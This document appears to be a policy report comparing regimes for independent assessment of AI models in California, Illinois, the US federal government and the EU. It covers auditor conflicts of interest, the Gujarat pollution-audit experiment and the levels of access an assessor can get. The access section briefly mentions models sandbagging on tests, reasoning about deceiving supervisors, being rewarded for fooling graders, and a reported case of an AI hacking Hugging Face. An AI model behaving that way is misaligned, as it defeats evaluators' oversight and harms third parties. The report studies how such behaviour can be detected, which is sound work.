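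If an auditor breaks the rules, the public can report it through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. Any penalty for a company that fails its audit would have to come from the underlying law it broke.

The two acts are not fully consistent. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Yet it also lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to explain whether an IVO that only tests models belongs on the register. It may also designate IVOs a year before the register opens.

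The Assembly committee noted in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits, and neither act adds one.

### Illinois: a duty on developers

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that the law's annual independent audit goes beyond the laws of California and New York. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so avoiding them would be costly for a developer.

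The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The term covers a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first meets the definition if that is later. A start-up with little revenue is exempt even if its model is just as capable.

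The act largely lets each large developer set its own standard, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds, the safeguards that follow, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors.

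Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 500 questions about making biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives expert-level answers to more than 50. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test on the version it released, and that the right manager saw the score before approving the release. If the model gave 40 expert-level answers, the auditor would have no deviation from the framework to report, even if a biologist found that number alarming or thought the questions were too easy.

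The act's supporters could reply that legislators are in no position to pick the number 50, and that a developer with a lax limit must at least publish it. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should discourage developers from quietly loosening their limits just before a release, but it does not help much if every developer starts with a lax limit.

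No public body in Illinois approves auditors. The developer judges whether a candidate meets the act's conditions, and the state could object only afterwards. The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. A developer that wanted its audit to carry more weight could hire one of California's IVOs, though neither state's law links the two schemes.

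The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting notes and copies. These rules may be justified when the documents describe how to get past a model's safeguards, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove later what it saw.

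The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The public will learn much less from a covered audit in California.

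The developer makes the redactions and can remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Even when the attorney general asks for the report, the act provides only for access "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected the state to obtain some of them, but the act gives it no clear right to demand one. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the copy should be available if a court orders the developer to produce it in that period.

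A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it would be trivial. A bad audit does not stop a release, so its main effect is to give the attorney general evidence and the developer's critics material to cite.

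Like California, Illinois will have a public register, but the act's register will list the developers that need an auditor rather than the auditors. From 1 January 2027, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it files a disclosure statement naming its main owners and pays a share of the cost of running the scheme.

### The federal government: promises, early access and three bills

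Six AI companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and board scrutiny. Outside auditors or evaluators are to assess whether a company's controls work. The company's internal teams then deal with the risks identified, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response.

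Each company therefore chooses its own assessor, who examines its controls and reports to its board. Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads its terms as telling the companies to "police yourselves". The board committee could still be useful, because it gives an assessor someone to go to when managers dispute a finding. Open Magazine reported that, at the time of the signing, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

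If it did, that could affect Illinois. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A voluntary accord almost certainly would not meet that condition. A binding version might, but probably only if it said who can act as an auditor and what the audit must cover.

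The federal government's other initiative relies on early access to models rather than on private assessors. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access gives infrastructure operators, such as those running a power grid, time to fix weaknesses that a new model could exploit.

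The order also provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). There are reasonable grounds for classifying them, since a published test of whether a model can break into a power grid would show attackers where to look, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the administration has also kept the framework itself secret. On 9 September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The administration was still refusing to publish the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

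Participation is formally voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts both episodes and concludes that the result amounts to licensing in practice. This may be the harshest of the regimes described here for developers, because the government can take a model off the market and developers cannot look up the standard they have to meet.

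Members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give federal oversight a firmer legal basis, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
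- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act most clearly favours government evaluators. The other two could allow private assessors to carry out tests, but the government would still decide whether to block a model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

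### The European Union: certified products and inspected models

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI products separately from the general-purpose models behind them. For products, it uses "notified bodies", the testing and certification organisations that already check goods such as medical devices. A national authority approves and monitors each body. The body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors, and it cannot sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement.

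Most "high-risk" AI systems are not assessed by a notified body. A company that sells software for screening job applicants or scoring loan applicants checks its own product against the act. Outside assessment is compulsory mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have not fully applied the official technical standards, often because those standards do not exist yet. It is also compulsory for AI inside products that already need outside certification under another law, as many medical devices do.

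When a notified body examines a biometric system, it reviews the company's quality management and technical documents against the act's requirements, such as those on data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It can also inspect training data, ask for more tests, and examine the trained model if it cannot otherwise determine whether the system complies. Its certificate lasts up to four years, but the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the company does not correct the problem in time. An EU database records who issued the certificate and when it expires, though entries for police and border systems are not public.

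A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. A notified body that breaks its own obligations faces fines on the same scale, which are a much stronger deterrent than removal from California's register.

The act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as biometrics and hiring, and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

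The act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Those that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too.

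This commitment does not apply if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and cannot find a qualified outside evaluator. The code describes what makes an evaluator qualified, but nobody licenses evaluators, so the developer decides whether its search has failed. Licensing could help even without new duties on developers, because a public list of licensed evaluators would make it hard for a developer to claim that none was available. The developer reports its results, including any outside evaluators' reports, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the public may get only a summary.

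The Commission can also evaluate a model itself when a developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and were not delayed. It may demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose fines with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

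The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, including members of a scientific panel that can also alert it to dangerous models. Stan reported that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. An expert evaluating a model for the Commission may run the same tests as a private assessor in California, but would act with the Commission's legal authority and would not need to win the developer's business.

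### Licensed assessors or government testers

The case for state testing is strongest for rare risks that could kill many people. A good test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon depends on knowing which steps most people fail at, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A government can also compel a developer to provide access and can stop a release, while a private assessor can do neither unless a law or contract allows it. A government also does not lose a client when it reports bad news. Few companies train models on the scale that Illinois regulates, which weakens the usual objection that the state cannot inspect everyone.

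The best case for licensed private assessors is that governments have their own interests in AI. A government may want a powerful model for its armed forces, may want its national companies to stay ahead, or may be in a dispute with a particular developer. If it is the only tester and its tests are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked a model because the model was dangerous. For example, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June may have been fully justified, but the public had no published standard by which to judge it. With several licensed assessors working to a public standard, a developer could get a second opinion and outsiders could compare the findings.

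Private assessors also have the advantage for ordinary products, because a state agency could not examine every companion chatbot and hiring tool. Virginia's estimate of two new staff suggests that legislatures are prepared to fund few such positions.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly committee, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for mandatory testing of the most capable models by a "qualified third party". The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. Amodei compares this to aviation regulation and says the release of models that do not meet high safety standards should be blocked or reversed. The company's accompanying framework would give evaluators access to its most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. Evaluators would publish their own reviews, with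 few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information, and could comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has a commercial interest in their details, but its proposed rules on publication are stricter than those in Illinois law.

The right choice probably depends on the risk. For the few models that could contribute to mass casualties, the state should run or commission the tests and have the power to block a release. A published standard and a separate public review by outside evaluators should hold the state accountable. For the larger number of ordinary applications, licensed assessors are more realistic, provided the government sets the limit on harm and some companies are required to use them. The EU's structure comes closest to this division, but it lets companies assess most high-risk products themselves.

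The table covers the measures that governments had adopted or agreed by early December 2026, and so leaves out the three bills in Congress.

| Regime | Who admits assessors | Who must undergo assessment | Standard | Who sees the result | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | A state agency designates IVOs; rules due by January 2028 | Nobody | Methods the IVO proposes; no set limit on risk | The client; the state gets a report on methods | The IVO can lose its designation; no penalty for the system |
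| California, AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors; compulsory from January 2029 | Nobody | State law and recognised industry standards | The client | The auditor can lose its registration; no new penalty for the client |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses within statutory rules | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The act and the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
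| White House accord | Nobody; the developer chooses | Companies that signed, by promise only | The developer's own controls | The developer and its board committee | The developer decides on a response |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No private assessors; the government tests | Nobody, on paper | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework | The government | No penalty for declining, but the government has used export controls |
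| EU, high-risk products | National authorities approve notified bodies | Some biometric systems and some regulated products | The AI Act and product safety law | The company and authorities; some certificate details are public | Loss of the certificate; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, code of practice | Nobody; the developer chooses qualified evaluators | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with exceptions | The code and the developer's own framework | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The Commission can investigate under the AI Act |
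| EU, Commission evaluations | The Commission uses its staff or appoints experts | Any general-purpose model the Commission decides to evaluate | The AI Act | The Commission and the developer | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

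## Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under most of the regimes now planned or in force, the company under assessment chooses and pays its own assessor. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 but have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

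### How a client can influence its own verdict

A company that needs its companion chatbot assessed for self-harm risk might invite four firms to bid and pick the one known for being easy to work with. It then negotiates the scope, deadline and fee with that firm. If the assessor finds harmful replies at twice the permitted rate and reports this, the company can dispute the finding, push for a narrower test, and hire one of the other three bidders next year.

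In a hypothetical case, an assessor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client, and a favourable report would probably keep the client for another five years, which is worth $500,000. If anyone discovered that the report was false, the assessor would lose $4 million of other business. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $200,000, so a false report would be profitable. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $800,000, which is more than the assessor would gain by keeping the client.

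Few assessors would do this calculation. The pressure comes mostly from lenient firms keeping their clients and strict ones losing them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how an audit firm gains from a reputation for leniency. It also cites work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so even honest auditors can lose their impartiality. Another study it cites compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

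Assessors need an AI developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, which gives developers further influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or pays for the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the matter.

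### When competition makes assessors better

One argument for letting developers choose their assessor is that they can replace one that is slow or doesn't understand their product. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, wants licensed verifiers to compete partly for this reason. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects a market of private auditors to grow quickly when demand rises and to offer a wider variety of skills, although it names repeat business as a threat to independence.

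Whether competition among assessors raises or lowers quality depends on who bears the losses from a wrong verdict. An insurer that covers injury claims against a chatbot company loses money if an assessor misses a serious flaw, so it will look for the assessor that misses least. A developer that expects to pay for injuries itself has a similar reason to want a strict assessor, at least for harms that a court could trace to it. But if the harm falls on users who cannot recover their losses, the developer gains most from a cheap and favourable report, and assessors will compete to provide one. The protection against injury claims that Fathom suggests as a reward for verification could therefore weaken a developer's reason to choose a good assessor.

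The law can also make assessors liable for harm caused by their mistakes. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. People injured by an assessor's carelessness could not sue it. The likely argument for immunity is that one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any assessor, so few firms would enter the market without it. A cap on damages would meet most of that concern and leave assessors some incentive to be careful.

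Governments could also pay assessors for accuracy. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a version of Hadfield and Clark's market in which the government sets the incentives that private regulators face. If the reward were a bounty for each unsafe system caught, an assessor so vigilant that its clients all behaved well would earn nothing. A regular payment that the assessor forfeits when it misses something it should have found avoids this problem.

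Auditors have their own reasons to want tougher rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them. A-LIGN would benefit from this, but the economics support its argument, because a buyer who cannot tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one has little reason to pay more for the thorough one.

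### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing who chooses and pays auditors changes what the auditors report. They ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Most were textile factories.

Under the normal practice, which dated from a court order in 1996, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000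 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, and many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers left 240 plants under these rules and randomly selected the other 233 for new ones:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
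- **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules and found that auditors often understated pollution. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

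The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

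Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audit visits. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It cut off utilities or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

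The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the drop in false reports. Much of the estimated fall comes from a few control plants with very high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

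The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when incentive pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the rules depended on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and do no work, and without random assignment, even an auditor that faced checks would gain from a reputation for leniency.

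### What carries over to AI

The experiment's most useful lesson for AI may be that licensing alone does not make assessors reliable. Gujarat already certified its auditors, required them to have relevant degrees, rotated them and threatened to strike off those who cheated. The proposed IVO schemes rely on similar measures. These measures failed in Gujarat because the plants still chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone checked the results. A state that licensed IVOs but let developers choose and pay them should expect the same pressures.

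An auditor in Gujarat could invent a number, but an AI assessor who does bad work is probably more likely to accept a narrow scope, stop testing early or interpret an ambiguous result favourably. These failings are harder to prove than an invented number.

Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An AI assessment can take weeks of skilled work and needs access that the developer controls. By the time a second team arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. Two honest red teams can also disagree because one tried an attack that the other missed. If assessors earned more for agreeing with a second team, as in Gujarat, the best might lose money for finding something unusual, and all would have a reason to stick to obvious tests.

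Random assignment would also do less for the most advanced models, because few developers build them. If there were six developers and four qualified assessors, each assessor would soon be assigned the same client again. Constant rotation would also waste effort, since an assessor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex settings like this.

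Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was known to act on them. California's new laws attach no penalty to an unfavourable assessment, so better incentives for assessors there might make reports more accurate without making products safer, unless buyers, insurers or courts act on the reports.

The experiment transfers best to ordinary applications such as companion chatbots, because there are many of them, much of the testing is automatic, and an assessor can save the test conversations for someone else to regrade.

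### Taking the choice away from the developer

When a public body assigns assessors, developers can't shop around and assessors have no reason to please them. The body has to know enough to match an assessor to a product, because a developer with a bad match cannot simply switch to another. The body also needs some independence from politicians, since an administration could use assignments to help or punish a particular company. That independence may be difficult to secure in the United States at present. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre are reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to do so, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

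In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would act as a neutral intermediary and assign auditors to audits. It would also put AI auditing firms under direct government oversight, accredit them against minimum standards, and provide stable funding so that new firms could enter the field. AI companies would pay for the system through an opt-in fee.

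The proposal rightly separates paying the auditor from choosing it, but participation is voluntary. A developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out, leaving more careful companies to pay for the system. Requiring developers above a certain size to take part would fix this. The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so it wants them to oversee private auditors instead of testing models themselves. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would face some of the same influence. Selecting auditors at random from a published list of qualified ones would leave officials less room to interfere.

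An industry-wide levy can pay for assessments without a public body assigning an assessor to each developer. Every large developer pays into a fund, and the fund pays the assessors. No single company can then punish an assessor by withholding payment, although the industry as a whole could still lobby to keep the fund small. The levy would do little good if each developer still chose its own assessor, because assessors would still need to please developers.

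American accounting shows that a large levy can work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies and required it to set an annual "accounting support fee", according to the Federal Register (2012). Accounting Today put the board's 2025 budget at $399.7 million, of which the fee was to supply $374.9 million, or 94%. But the fee funds the board, while public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The example therefore better supports a levy to fund oversight of assessors than one to replace the fees their clients pay them.

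A smaller version would not need a new law. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. To qualify, assessors would need a record in red teaming and good internal security, and the fund would approve and update a set of testing methods. Companies could set this up soon, but a voluntary fund would depend on them continuing to pay after an embarrassing report.

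### Rules for assessors that developers still choose

Disclosing funding is the easiest remedy. Readers learn when to be suspicious, and embarrassment may lead an assessor to drop a client that provides most of its income. Desai, whose firm sells assessments, wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins and document how they manage conflicts. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and a customer who learns that a developer paid for a report still can't tell whether the payment affected it.

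Financial disclosure also misses personal ties. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, though OpenAI has paid computing costs for it. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. The marriage is not evidence that the investigation was biased, but a sceptical reader would want to know about it.

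Bans on owning shares in developers and on consulting for them remove larger temptations. An assessor with shares in a developer loses money if its report delays a release, and one that designed a company's safety controls will be reluctant to report that they don't work. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, and California stops auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build. Virginia's original licensing bill, SB 384, would have required independence from the AI industry without defining it, but legislators replaced the bill with a study. A bill introduced in Ohio, HB 628, would also make such independence a condition of a licence, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A share ban has few drawbacks, but a broad consulting ban would exclude some of the firms best able to expand quickly. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set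 up an evaluation practice, Kalkar and colleagues report, and a large consultancy may earn far more from advising AI companies than from assessing them. Neither ban covers the assessment fee or would stop the founders of a small assessment firm from hoping that a developer will buy it, a possibility that *Both eyes open* raises.

Cooling-off periods reduce the conflicts of interest that arise when people move between assessors and AI companies. If an assessor's staff must wait a year before joining a company they assessed, they have less reason to write a favourable report in the hope of being hired. A wait in the other direction stops people from assessing their own recent work. In a field this small, however, these waits can greatly reduce the supply of qualified assessors, because former employees of AI companies are often the people who know how to test advanced models. According to Curi,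 AI companies and safety officials make this point too. A sensible rule would bar people from assessing their former employer for a year but let them assess its rivals.

Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff and warn of an ideological "monoculture". Assessors who share a developer's view of which risks matter could be completely honest and still overlook other risks. A waiting period cannot change how assessors think. Teams that include clinicians, security specialists or people from the affected communities would help more than another financial rule.

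### Checking verdicts again

Re-examining a sample of verdicts raises the chance that somebody discovers a bad one, which the other rules mostly don't affect. It works best where each assessor issues many verdicts. If a regulator re-examines 20% of verdicts at random, there is an 89% chance that it will check at least one of ten false verdicts from the same assessor. If an assessor issues only one verdict a year, for a single large developer, the chance of a check in any year is only 20%. For the most advanced models, a regulator should therefore re-examine part of every assessment.

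This need not mean repeating the whole job. The first assessor could keep the exact version of the model, prompts, replies and grades. A second assessor could then regrade a sample of the replies, rerun some tests, and spend a few days looking for problems the first missed. Regrading is fairly cheap and would show whether the first assessor was too generous. New testing costs more, but it is the only way to find out whether the original tests were too easy. Reviewers should judge whether the first assessor's work was competent and honest, since a missed flaw alone does not show incompetence or dishonesty.

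As a related safeguard, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the administrator of a common fund choose a panel of other IVOs to review disputed findings, with a reserve within the fund paying for the review. They adapted the idea from British financial regulation, where the regulator can order an independent expert review at a firm's expense. The panel could help an assessor whose client disputes a result. It would be less useful when both sides are happy with a false result, so it cannot replace random checks.

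### Too few assessors, and free access

Most of these remedies assume there are enough qualified assessors to choose from. *Ecosystem Requirements*, by the US government agency NTIA, reported a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI practices and the supply, and called for more investment in training. Kalkar and colleagues still describe the pool of evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Fortune reports that AVERI, the institute that campaigns for audits of advanced models, faces the same shortage of qualified people.

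Assessors depend on developers for more than fees, which limits the bargaining power they gain from the shortage. Testing a model thoroughly can require many queries, which a nonprofit may be unable to afford without free access or computing credits. A developer that grants these as a favour can withdraw them, or give them only to groups whose methods it likes. An assessor could truthfully say that it took no money from a developer and still be unable to work without the developer's help.

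Free access is much less of a problem when the developer has no discretion over it. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of models that could pose systemic risks must give external evaluators free access for testing, Fortune reported. That removes part of the cost, but the developer still chooses the evaluators. A public body or common fund could choose them instead and give them computing credits that no single developer could cancel.

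Strict independence rules will worsen the shortage of assessors at first. A regulator could start by banning share ownership and fees that depend on the result, since those rules would exclude few competent people, and then lengthen cooling-off periods as more assessors qualify. Training assessors will take longer than passing a law. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, and if only a handful of firms can do them by then, developers will have little choice of auditor and the state will find it hard to disqualify a bad one.

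## What the assessor may see, and what an audit of company practice can show

An assessor can check a claim only if it has the access needed to do so, even if it has no financial ties to the developer. Someone who can only use a company's public chatbot may discover that it gives harmful replies, but will not find out whether the company knew about them before release.

### Seven levels of access

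Suppose a developer has built a general-purpose model that will also power a companion chatbot. An assessor could get seven kinds of access, not necessarily in this order, and may interview staff without ever seeing the model's weights.

An assessor given only the public product signs up like any other customer. The assessor can then check that the app shows a crisis line when a user mentions suicide, but cannot check the company's figure for how often that safeguard fails, because nobody can type enough conversations by hand.

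A programming interface lets the assessor's own software send the model thousands of messages under fixed settings. Researchers call this "black-box" access because the assessor sees only the inputs and outputs. With this access, the assessor can check a claim that the model gives harmful replies in fewer than 1 in 10,000 at-risk conversations, at least for the kinds of conversation it has written. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it works on any system, however the developer built it. But a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and black-box tests cannot reliably distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that would reveal it in response to a cleverer prompt.

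To help the assessor tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or is only withholding it, the developer can provide a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything, and switch off the filters around it. If this version gives no useful help with making a nerve agent, the claim that the model lacks the knowledge becomes much more credible. The assessor still cannot rule out that the model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

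Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually hide the raw text from customers. An assessor who has that text, along with logs of the model's actions in earlier tests and in use inside the company, can check a claim that 5,000 recorded runs contain no discussion of deceiving the model's supervisors. The assessor still cannot check any reasoning that the model did not write down.

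The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run, alter and study the model. An assessor who has the weights can train the model further on a few hundred harmful examples, then repeat the tests to check whether the safeguards survive. The weights do not show how the model was trained, so the assessor cannot use them to confirm that the developer kept the test questions out of the training data.

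Training records fill that gap. They include the training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) and logs of the computing power each job used. An assessor can search the data for test questions, or check a claim that training never rewarded the model for fooling its graders. The assessor cannot tell from these records whether the person who approved the release had read the results.

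To audit company practice, the assessor needs access to staff and to internal documents, such as minutes, incident reports and approval emails. It can then check a claim that the release committee saw a failed test and delayed the launch until engineers had fixed the problem, but confirming that claim does not show that the model is safe.

For some claims, documents are more useful to an assessor than the model. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The nonprofit METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two, a figure an assessor might never have learned from testing the model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.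 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### What assessors got in 2025 and 2026

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) already argued for deeper access, objecting that assessors of the leading models could usually only send queries and read the replies. Access to the weights would let them attack a model more effectively and study its inner workings, and training records and internal documents would help them design better tests.

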